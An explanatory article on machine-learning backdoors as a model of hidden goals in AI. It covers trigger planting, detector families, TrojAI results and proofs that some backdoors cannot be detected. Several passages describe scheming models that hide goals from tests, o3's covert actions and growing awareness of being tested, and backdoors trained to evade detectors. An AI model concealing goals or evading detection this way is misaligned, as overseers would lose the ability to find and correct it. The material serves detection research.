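# Backdoors trained to evade detectors as a model of adversarially hidden goals

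## Backdoors, hidden goals and why one is used to study the other

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has put into a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. Security researchers also call backdoors trojans. They have mostly treated them as a supply-chain problem, because a company that downloads a model, or pays someone else to train one, cannot easily tell what else the model has learned to do.

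AI safety researchers have since started using backdoored models to study hidden goals. They worry that an AI system could come out of training with a goal its developers do not know about, and could behave well as long as anyone is checking. Confirmed examples of such systems are hard to find, but researchers can build backdoored models to their own specifications.

### A digit classifier with a backdoor

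A neural network that reads handwritten digits takes a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image and outputs one of ten labels, 0 to 9. Whoever trains it can also train it to output "8" whenever a small patch of bright pixels sits in the corner of the image, whatever the digit is. Without the patch, the network still labels a 3 as 3. The patch is called the trigger, and "8" is the target label. Images without the patch are clean inputs, and a clean model is one that has learned the same task without the extra behaviour.

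*BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), contains the original version of this example. Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where ordinary images are always dark. They added mislabelled images to the training data to teach the network to respond to this pixel, and tried all ninety ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

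Two numbers describe any backdoor in a classifier: accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. If 1,000 test images carry the patch and the network labels 985 of them "8", the attack success rate is 98.5%. For their 2022 competition, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues required the backdoored networks that teams built to have an attack success rate above 97%.

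A buyer who checks the network on held-out images sees only the first number, because those images are all clean. As Gu and colleagues pointed out, validation testing alone therefore cannot reveal the backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, since the buyer does not know the trigger's size or even that it is a patch. Even if the buyer knew it was a patch of five by five pixels, each black or white, there would be about 34 million patterns and 576 places to put each one on the image, or some 19 billion candidates.

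The digit reader is a toy, but the same method worked on US traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network took 90% of triggered stop signs for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

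### Looking for the backdoor

Backdoor detection can refer to two different tasks. In model-level detection, the inspector receives a model and must judge whether it contains a backdoor, without seeing an input that triggers it. In input-time detection, the inspector also receives the input the model is currently processing, and must judge whether that input is activating a backdoor. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the terms "static" and "dynamic" for the same distinction.

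Input-time detection has the advantage of examining the input that contains the trigger. However, it cannot identify a bad model until the trigger appears, when the model is already in use. Model-level detection could in principle prevent a bad model from being deployed, but it has to find evidence of a response to a trigger that the inspector has not seen.

Inspectors also differ in what they can access. With white-box access, they can read the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it computes) and its activations (its internal states while it processes an input). With output-only access, often called black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the answers, as a chatbot user does. A developer has white-box access to its own models, but an outside customer usually does not. Either kind of access can be used for either job. With white-box access, for example,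 one inspector might scan a model's parameters before release, while another might watch its activations as each request comes in.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each case a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The standard measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

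For a small test it can be worked out by hand. Suppose a detector scores three clean models at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three backdoored ones at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. That gives nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model at 0.5 beats the clean ones at 0.2 and 0.4 but loses to the one at 0.6, so it wins two of its three pairs. The models at 0.7 and 0.9 win all of theirs. The total is eight wins out of nine:

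AUROC = (2 + 3 + 3) / 9 = 8/9 ≈ 89%

A detector that guesses at random scores 50% on average, and one that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one scores 100%. A score well below 50% means the detector tends to rank clean models above backdoored ones, so anyone who noticed this could get a good detector by reversing its scores.

Using the scores above to detect backdoors requires a cut-off, above which a model is flagged. A cut-off of 0.45 flags all three backdoored models and one clean model, while a cut-off of 0.65 flags no clean models but misses one backdoored model. The AUROC is 89% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

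### Hidden goals and scheming

A hidden goal is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour in some situations and that its developers do not know about. A goal can be hidden without anyone concealing it. For example, a language model might have picked up a loyalty to one country that shows only in conversations about certain disputes, and its developers might have missed it because they never asked about those disputes.

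Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, is the more specific worry that a model behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue a different goal later. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers the tracks so well that the trader appears both law-abiding and more successful than an honest colleague. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word more narrowly, for models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put the chance of this at roughly 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat better than humans and was trained with standard methods. His main reason was that doing well in training would serve a very wide range of goals, so training could produce a model with any of them and the model would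 still perform well. Whether the later goal is power or something else makes little difference to detecting scheming.

Testing whether a detector works on scheming models requires some models that are scheming, some that are not, and a reliable record of which is which. Such a collection does not occur naturally, partly because a schemer, as Carlsmith notes, pretends to be aligned on the very tests designed to reveal its motives. OpenAI encountered a version of this problem when it worked with the evaluation group Apollo Research to train the model o3 against covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which by itself lowers the rate. Such training can remove scheming or teach a model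 to hide it better, and the two results look alike from outside.

Even when a model says something plainly false, it can be hard to tell whether it is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe several ways to mislabel such cases. An opossum plays dead by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and it takes careful experiments to tell which of the two a language model resembles. Role-play also makes labelling difficult. In one published honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have been breached, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which the test would count as dishonest, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a character in a short story might. This may have been deception, or the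 model may have been writing the fiction it took the prompt to request. Smith and colleagues think apparent deception in real use is often no easier to label, and sometimes harder, because it has more possible explanations.

### Why a planted backdoor can stand in

Biologists who cannot experiment on the organism they care about use one they can breed and control. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic proposed the same approach for AI. They argued that models that are very good at deceiving will evade the available detectors, so research should begin with models that are known to be deceptive because someone designed them that way. An AI model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test methods of finding it.

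Backdoored models are among the most common model organisms, partly because their bad behaviour appears only in some circumstances, as a schemer's would. Ordinary tests miss it because those circumstances don't come up in them. The experimenter also knows which models have backdoors and what triggers them, which provides the labels needed to compute an AUROC, and can train as many models as the statistics require. Mazeika and colleagues trained 8,000 networks for their competition.

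ARC spelled out the correspondence term by term. The digit classifier fits into it as follows.

| Backdoor research | The digit classifier | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Reads digits correctly, with or without the patch | Model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored model | Reads digits correctly until the patch appears | Model that behaves well until it meets signs that it has left training |
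| Trigger | The patch | Those signs, which ARC calls a "defection trigger" |

The table leaves out the attacker. Somebody plants a backdoor, whereas a scheming model would come out of ordinary training without an attacker. ARC handles this difference by treating the training process itself as the adversary. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024), Jacob Hilton, who presented the work for ARC, called this a worst-case assumption about training.

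How well backdoors represent hidden goals is an open question, and some doubts apply to all model organisms. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model that misbehaves on a trigger phrase may have only a conditioned reflex. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that how researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily others can find it. They examined 19 small language models with planted quirks, using a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. The tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So if planting a behaviour damages the model, a detection method can look worse than it is. Crude planting can also make a method look better than it is, because narrow training sometimes leaves traces in the activations that reveal the behaviour.

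### Backdoors that resist inspection

An ordinary backdoor is not built to withstand a search, and resistance to search is one thing that would make a scheming model hard to catch. Gu and colleagues needed their networks to pass a validation test, but they made no effort to disguise the networks' internals. Plots of the first layer of two of their digit networks showed filters that appeared only to recognise the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. By the time of the 2022 competition, detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on standard backdoors, according to Mazeika and colleagues.

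Work on language models has the same gap. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant classified all five correctly within two hours. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, which Treutlein and colleagues list as a next step. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) noticed that language models with planted behaviours often confessed when asked. They considered this unrealistic for studying models that might hide their misalignment, so they trained their models further not to confess.

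A scheming model could come under pressure to hide its goal in two ways. If the model understands that its developers would remove its goal once they found it, it has its own reason to hide the goal. The developers may also create this pressure unintentionally. Suppose they retrain the model each time a detector finds something, and stop once it finds nothing. The retraining may have removed the goal, or it may have selected for a form of the goal that this detector misses.

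The maker of an evasive backdoor trains the model both to respond to a trigger and to score as ordinary on one or more detectors. The experiment then includes pressure to hide, while the experimenter still knows which models have backdoors. The questions are whether inspectors can still find such backdoors, and how much we can learn from either result about finding a goal that a model has reason or pressure to conceal.

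People have drawn two opposite conclusions. One is reassuring: if even backdoors designed to fool detectors leave marks in a network's parameters, a concealed goal should also leave marks that a good enough detector can find. Mazeika and colleagues called the marks left by such backdoors "good news for defenders". ARC draws a more worrying conclusion for model-level detection under worst-case assumptions. If some backdoors provably can't be found by any efficient inspection, a concealed goal may be impossible to find that way too.

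## What backdoor detectors measure

Whether a backdoor can be detected depends partly on what the detector measures. For the digit classifier, the four main families of detector would measure, respectively, how few pixels force the network to answer "8", how it responds to a handful of odd test images, the averages and extremes of its parameters, and what its neurons do as it processes an image. Each family relies on a particular difference between backdoored and clean models, and misses backdoors that don't produce it.

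### Trigger inversion

To make a clean network classify a 3 as an 8, you have to add the strokes that close its two loops, and a 1 needs much more added ink. In the backdoored network, one small patch in the corner is enough for any digit. The smallest change that turns *every* image into an "8" therefore can't be larger than the patch, while forcing all images into any other label should take a much larger change.

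*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a detector based on this difference. It is the standard example of trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave and treats that change as evidence of a backdoor. The inspector needs white-box access and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

For each label, the search adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. If x is the original image, the altered image is

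x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(target label, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

across the clean images, where f is the network. The loss shrinks as the network gives the target label to more of the altered images. The term |m| adds up the mask values, so it is roughly the number of changed pixels, and λ sets how heavily that number counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ as the search went along, so that more than 99% of the images still ended up with the target label. The inspector doesn't have to try billions of patches one at a time, because the gradient of this sum shows how to change every pixel at once to reduce it.

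After one search per label, the inspector has ten masks and compares their sizes. Suppose they come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size in pixels | 62 | 55 | 71 | 66 | 58 | 74 | 60 | 69 | 12 | 64 |

The median size is 63. The ten sizes differ from it by 1, 8, 8, 3, 5, 11, 3, 6, 51 and 1 pixels, and the median of those differences is 5.5. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation, and multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Label 8 then has an "anomaly index" of

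(63 − 12) / (1.4826 × 5.5) ≈ 6.3

A label counts as suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small. The detector therefore reports a backdoor whose target is "8". Label 1, which has the next smallest mask, has an index of about 1. If label 8 had needed a mask of 48 pixels, its index would have been 1.8 and the detector would have passed the network. The size cut-off depends on how much the other labels' mask sizes vary, so it isn't a fixed number of pixels.

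Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. In two of the backdoored networks, the method also flagged labels that nobody had tampered with, including those for 23 of the 1,283 people in a face-recognition network.

The patch that the search recovers can differ from the one the attacker used. In the digit network, the attacker's patch covered 16 pixels and the recovered one covered 12, in the same corner. In another face network, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found one of about 311 in a different part of the image. Both triggers worked. That network had learned a broader backdoor than the attacker designed, and the search found the smallest trigger for it.

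A negative result is harder to interpret, because the search may have been designed for the wrong kind of trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, pointed out that earlier methods assume a fixed pattern and so miss backdoors that respond to a change in the style of the whole image. The search can also get stuck. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, attributed this to multiplying the mask by the pattern, since the best value of each depends on the other. They tested four networks with a backdoor that responds to a slight warping of the image. Neural Cleanse gave the networks indices between 1.03 and 1.74, so it would have passed all four. A search without a mask gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15.

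Text causes a further problem for the search because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection, describes several ways around this. One method, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the search can adjust these probabilities smoothly. It then checks whether the model's classification depends unusually strongly on the presence of any of the words it found likely. On 3,839 language classifiers, about half of them backdoored, it reached an AUROC of around 90%.

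### Meta-classifiers

Neural Cleanse works only if its designers guessed correctly what a backdoor looks like. A meta-classifier instead learns from examples to label models "clean" or "backdoored", based on either the whole model or its answers to chosen queries.

The best-known one is Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu, Wang and colleagues presented in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). For each task, they trained 2,048 clean "shadow models" and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, they randomly chose the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label, and the share of training data to tamper with. They wanted enough variety that a real attacker's backdoor would resemble something in the collection.

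A classifier can't easily take in a whole network, so MNTD represents each one by its answers to ten queries. For a network with ten labels, ten queries give 100 numbers. The queries begin as random noise, and random queries are not very informative, because backdoored and clean networks agree on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the queries and the classifier together, by minimising

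Σᵢ L( META( fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x₁₀); θ ), bᵢ )

over both the queries x₁ to x₁₀ and the classifier's own parameters θ. Here fᵢ is a shadow model, bᵢ records whether it has a backdoor, META is the classifier and L is the size of its error. At each step, the gradient runs back from the error through the classifier, through the shadow models and into the pixels of the queries. The queries drift towards images on which backdoored networks answer differently from clean ones. This training requires white-box access to the shadow models, which the inspector owns. The suspect model only has to answer ten queries, so output-only access is enough.

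MNTD averaged an AUROC of over 97% across tasks that included images, speech commands, electricity-meter readings and film reviews. On small colour photographs with patch triggers, it scored 92% and Neural Cleanse 54%. The shadow models for that task were poor, since Xu and colleagues assumed that an inspector has little data. They classified only 39% of photographs correctly, against 61% for the models under inspection, and the meta-classifier learned from them anyway. (These results are for attackers who ignore the detector, and an attacker who knows about it can lower them.)

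Xu and colleagues also tried a version of their detector that learned from clean models alone and flagged anything that differed from them. On the electricity data, its AUROCs were 94% and almost 100%. On handwritten digits, its AUROC was 62% for patch triggers and no better than chance for triggers blended into the whole image, while the full version scored above 99% on both. For some tasks, then, the detector needs examples of backdoored models as well as clean ones.

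### Weight statistics

A weight-based detector examines the model's parameters without running the model. The clearest reason to expect a backdoor to leave a trace in the weights comes from the last layer of a classifier. This layer has one row of weights per label, and a label's score is the sum of the network's internal features, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. In most common architectures, those features are never negative. A network trained to label any image with a certain patch as "8" must map a much wider range of features to "8" than to other digits. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego found that, as a result, large positive weights build up in the target label's row. A simple detector can therefore add up each row and test whether one total is an outlier.

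Other teams summarised the weights in every layer. Reese and colleagues list features including the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the standard deviation, various measures of a weight matrix's overall size, and its singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from clean and backdoored models which combinations of features go with a backdoor. Entrants in the 2022 competition used weight-based detectors too.

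Weights are hard to compare across models because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so the weight in row 5, column 12 of one network may not correspond to the weight in the same place in another. Some statistics, such as the mean and the singular values, don't depend on the order. A cruder fix is to sort all the weights in a layer before comparing them. On digit networks from the 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUROC of a simple linear detector from 54% to 87%, and on traffic-sign networks it raised it from 44% to 90%.

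Sorting made detection worse when the models had all started from the same pretrained network. For one group of image classifiers, AUROC fell from 100% to 80%. Neurons in the same position probably still correspond across such models, so sorting discards useful information. For these models, it is better to subtract the weights of a shared reference model and examine the difference.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's detector processed all the models in a TrojAI malware round in about ten minutes, whereas Neural Cleanse needed 5.2 hours to search every label of a single face-recognition network. But weight analysis gives the inspector only a probability that the model has a backdoor. A suspicious set of singular values doesn't show what the backdoor does or when it activates, whereas trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that anyone can try on the model.

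### Activation statistics

Detectors that read activations need inputs, because a model has activations only while it is processing something. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) proposed an early method, which checks a model's training data. More often, activation-based detectors check inputs as the model processes them, which is called input-time detection.

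Backdoor detectors rely on triggered inputs putting the model into an unusual internal state. While testing Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues picked out the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trigger. In a digit-recognition network, these neurons had an average activation of 1.19 on clean images and 4.74 on triggered ones. In a traffic-sign network, the averages were 43 and 304. The backdoor still worked when the rest of the layer was set to zero.

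An inspector who has never seen the trigger can still measure how far an activation is from the typical one. Suppose that on trusted inputs one neuron averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two vary independently. A new input gives activations of 12 and 4. The first neuron is one standard deviation from its mean and the second is six, so the combined distance is √(1² + 6²) ≈ 6.1. Real neurons are correlated, and the general formula, the Mahalanobis distance, corrects for that:

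d = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here h is the list of activations, μ is their averages on trusted inputs, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. An input can score highly even if every neuron is within its normal range, as long as trusted inputs never produce that combination of activations. The inspector needs only ordinary inputs to estimate μ and Σ, but anything unfamiliar will raise the score, so a badly lit photograph might score as highly as a trigger.

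A linear probe is more selective. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so that a high total indicates that the backdoor is active. Training one requires activations labelled by whether the backdoor was active. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have these for the model being inspected, so the probe has to learn from other triggers, or from a substitute that the inspector hopes will give the same direction in activation space.

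Using any of this to judge a whole model requires either a good guess at the trigger or a trace of the backdoor that shows on clean inputs. As part of TrojAI, researchers at SRI found such a trace in software agents trained to cross a simulated room containing lava. They measured how much small changes in each agent's observations would shift its choice of action. Observing lava pushed a clean agent away from the lava, but in the example Reese and colleagues give, the backdoored agent showed no such push, even with no trigger present. A classifier trained on these sensitivities reached an AUROC of 99%, and 98% in a new set of randomised rooms without retuning. The backdoor had changed how the agents handled ordinary situations, even if their behaviour still looked fine.

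### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme held more than twenty detection rounds, covering image classifiers, object detectors, malware filters, game-playing agents and finally large language models.

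Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis worked best on smaller models, when the team had a good collection of reference models. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. The AUROCs from five of the later rounds give some idea of how far these conclusions hold. Each figure is the best they list for that family of methods in that round.

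| Round | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% | 96% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 99% | 86% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 75% | 93% |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 95% | 100% |
| Language models, April 2024 | none given | 100% |

The main evidence for trigger inversion is in the third and fifth rows. Detectors based on weight statistics clearly won the September 2022 round. The 100% for game-playing agents comes from the team that built the lava detector. That detector doesn't search for a trigger, so the result is weak evidence for trigger inversion.

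Weight analysis weakened partly because of model size. A backdoor's changes to the weights must together be strong enough to override the normal answer. If the changes are spread over 100 weights, each might have to shift by 0.1, but if they are spread over 10,000, each has to shift by only 0.001, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection did get worse as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues add that this isn't a clean comparison, because larger models also yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to avoid learning coincidences. Spare capacity also seems to matter, since a large network with an easy task has many weights the task doesn't need.

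The fall from 96% to 75% in object detection probably has another cause. The August 2022 round used two architectures and a single dataset, while the February 2023 round mixed several of each. The Purdue team, which led the February round, noted that the August setup favours backdoor detectors that learn from example models. Searching for a trigger depends less on such examples because it tests each model's behaviour directly, but it is slow. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detector in a round that allowed ten minutes, so the Purdue team had to write a faster one.

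The perfect score on language models came from a method called BAIT, which searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger also learns to continue that sentence once it has begun, and tends to do so even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of the reply to many unrelated prompts, and checks whether the words that follow are suspiciously predictable. In tests on 125 language models, it averaged an AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for five methods that searched for the trigger.

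The TrojAI round contained only twelve models. Ranking twelve models perfectly is unlikely to be luck (one chance in 924 if half have backdoors), but so few models can't represent much variety. In the next language-model round that Reese and colleagues discuss, from October 2024, every submitted detector scored below 60%. They describe detection in large language models as an unsolved problem.

Many detectors had also learned the peculiarities of a single round. NIST took detectors from three image rounds and ran them on the models from the other rounds. One team's entries for December 2020 did well on that round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. The Purdue team's entries for February 2021 carried over better, doing well on one earlier round and reasonably on the other. Within a round, detectors often scored better on their training models than on hidden ones. Some teams also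 tuned their detectors to the scoring rule. In a malware round scored by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, one team won with a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. Another version of that detector separated clean from backdoored models better, with an AUROC of 99.2% instead of 95.8%, but had a worse cross-entropy.

How the models had been trained also made a large difference to detection accuracy. The evaluators fitted a decision tree to each good detector's results to measure how much each setting contributed. In the August 2022 round, when models were split by the number of passes over the training data, detectors classified one group with 94% accuracy and the other with 75%. In September 2022, detectors were right about 87% of the networks that distinguished more than 15 traffic signs and 76% of those that distinguished fewer.

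These effects could reverse between rounds. Detectors struggled with less accurate networks in February 2021 and with more accurate ones in September 2022. The evaluators had few models to study. They estimated that the settings in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations, and they had analysed around 300. It is safer to conclude that detectors respond to much about a model besides the backdoor, and that a cut-off chosen for one way of training may be wrong for another.

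### Natural trojans

A detector that finds a working trigger may not have found a backdoor. Networks learn shortcuts from their training data. If nearly every cow in the data stands on grass, a network may rely on the grass to recognize cows. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for such weaknesses when they respond to a trigger even though nobody planted them.

Natural trojans can be surprisingly strong. Tao and colleagues took a publicly available, normally trained image classifier and searched for a pattern that would make it label sea turtles as kangaroos. They found one that covered 822 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels and worked on 70% of turtle pictures not used in the search. For the same switch, Neural Cleanse's search found a pattern that changed about 27,000 pixels and worked 28% of the time. Tao and colleagues also searched for a pattern for every pair of labels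 in a smaller network with ten labels, and these patterns worked 78% of the time on average. A better search therefore finds more natural trojans as well as more planted backdoors.

This produces false alarms. A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray tries to filter them out by comparing a suspicious trigger with the ordinary differences between two labels. If two people differ only in their noses, a face-recognition network should change its label when one person's nose is pasted onto the other's photograph. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two labels, then dismisses any trigger that works largely through those neurons and keeps the rest. Adding it to existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner.

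A patch's success rate alone does not show whether it approximates a planted trigger or exploits a natural weakness. In object detectors, patches that exploit natural weaknesses can work more than half the time, and a search that recovers a planted trigger only approximately may find a patch that works 50% to 70% of the time. A patch with a 60% success rate could therefore be either.

A positive result, then, shows that a small input change has a large effect on the model. A company worried about sabotage by a supplier needs more evidence to show that somebody put the effect there. A developer worried about hidden goals cares less about who was responsible than about whether the response serves some aim or is only a quirk like the turtle and the kangaroo, which none of these detectors measures.

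### What a hidden goal would have to be like

Trigger inversion could find a hidden goal only if a short cue produced a recognisable output in almost any context. A loyalty to one country might meet this condition if the country's name alone tilted every answer the same way. A scheming model's cue is more likely to be a conclusion that it has left training, which it could reach from many combinations of evidence. Its behaviour would then depend on the opportunity. There might be no short phrase to find, and the inspector would have to decide beforehand which behaviour to search for. BAIT avoids that decision only when the bad behaviour follows a fixed script.

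A meta-classifier could detect a hidden goal only if the goal changed the model's answers to a few chosen queries, in much the same way as in the classifier's training models. Someone would have to build those models first. MNTD did poorly on digits when trained only on clean models, which suggests that many well-behaved models might not be a substitute. Detection would also depend on how much hidden goals have in common. MNTD's random triggers varied, but most were patches or blends that led to a single label.

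Weight statistics require a comparison group. An inspector can train thousands of digit classifiers, but there are few large language models of any one design. If ordinary training tends to produce a hidden goal, all of these models may have it, leaving no clean ones for comparison. Detection would be easiest if the goal arose in a late and narrow stage of training, because the inspector could subtract the weights from before that stage. The difference would still include everything else the model had learned since.

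Activation distances would reveal a goal that, like a backdoor, is inactive on trusted inputs and active on the suspicious one. A schemer that also thought about its goal during tests would be harder to catch this way, because the inspector would have recorded that thinking as part of the model's typical state. A linear probe could still detect the goal if it corresponded to a consistent direction in the activations and the inspector had reliable examples of models that were and weren't pursuing such a goal.

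## Four meanings of "hard to detect"

A detector can miss a backdoor because the detector's designers looked in the wrong place, or because the backdoor leaves nothing to find. Researchers use words like "evasive" and "undetectable" for both cases and for some in between.

"Hard to detect" can mean four things, which are easier to tell apart for populations of models than for single models. Suppose one supplier trains digit classifiers honestly and another trains them with an evasive backdoor. Every training run starts from different random numbers, so each supplier produces a slightly different network each time. A detector receives one network and must judge which supplier made it.

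| Claim | Detectors that can't separate the two populations |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a fixed detector | One particular detector, built before the evasive networks |
| Evasion after retraining | Any detector of the same design, even one trained on examples of the evasive networks |
| Computational indistinguishability | Any detector that runs in a feasible amount of time |
| Statistical indistinguishability | Any detector at all, however much computing power it has |

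The claims get stronger down the table, because each also covers the detectors in the rows above it. Experiments can support the first two claims, but the last two need a proof because they cover detectors that nobody has built.

The usual definition of an undetectable backdoor is computational. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two populations apart, even with a full list of each network's weights. They also define a weaker, black-box version. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) contains a compact statement of what "can't tell apart" means. For every efficient detector D,

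| Pr[D flags a backdoored model] − Pr[D flags a clean model] | ≤ negl(λ)

λ is the security parameter, a number that sets the scale of the problem, and "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A negligible quantity eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and 1 over any other fixed power of λ. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. The definition describes what happens as λ grows, so it doesn't give the time needed to inspect a network of a given size.

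Under statistical indistinguishability, even a detector with unlimited running time can't reliably tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves this for a restricted class of networks, even when the detector can see all the weights. The backdoor is a secret that lets the trainer change any input substantially while the network's output barely changes. Someone with unlimited time could find such a secret by trying every candidate, but that wouldn't show that anyone had planted it, because honestly trained networks of this class have the same kind of weakness.

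The proof allows a small difference between the populations. This difference shrinks as the network's first layer compresses its input more, but too slowly to count as negligible. Statistical indistinguishability is therefore the stronger claim only if both definitions allow the same difference.

### Beating every known detector

Suppose an inspector can reduce each network to two features, each either high or low. In clean networks, each feature is high half the time, independently of the other. In backdoored networks, each is also high half the time, but the two always match. A detector that reads only one feature, whichever it is, has an AUROC of 50%. If all known detectors are of this kind, the backdoor evades them all. A new detector that checks whether the features match would flag all the backdoored networks and half of the clean ones, for an AUROC of 75%.

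It is also easy to confuse these two statements:

- For every detector, there is a backdoor that evades it (∀ detector ∃ backdoor).
- There is a backdoor that evades every detector (∃ backdoor ∀ detector).

The first doesn't imply the second. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of the first kind. It covers detectors that have no information about how the attacker altered the training data. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing for some combination of honest data and attack. This holds even if the detector has access to the training set and the exact distribution of honest data.

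If the number of possible examples is finite, a large enough training set could make detection possible, but it would have to be impractically large. For black-and-white digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, Pichler and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 10% would require at least 10¹¹⁶ training examples, while the standard collection of digit images has 70,000.

They call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility", but acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out detectors that work well against particular attacks. In their worked example, the detector checks one summary of the training data, and the attack leaves that summary unchanged. A detector that checked a different summary could still detect the attack.

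### A limit on every detector

The overlap between the two populations limits how well any detector can do. A detection rule can be scored by the share of backdoored networks it flags minus the share of clean networks it flags. The total variation distance, T, is the highest score any rule can achieve, whatever information it uses and however long it takes. T is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly. In the two-feature example, the best rule flags all the backdoored networks and half of the clean ones, so T is 0.5.

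Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used T to limit the AUROC of any detector. They were studying how to tell AI-written text from human writing, but their theorem holds for any two populations. At a given cut-off, suppose the detector flags a share f of the clean networks. By the definition of T, it flags at most f + T of the backdoored ones, and it can't flag more than all of them. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first. The highest possible curve rises from T to 1 as f goes from 0 to 1 − T, and then stays flat. The area under it is

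AUROC ≤ (1 − T)(1 + T)/2 + T = 1/2 + T − T²/2

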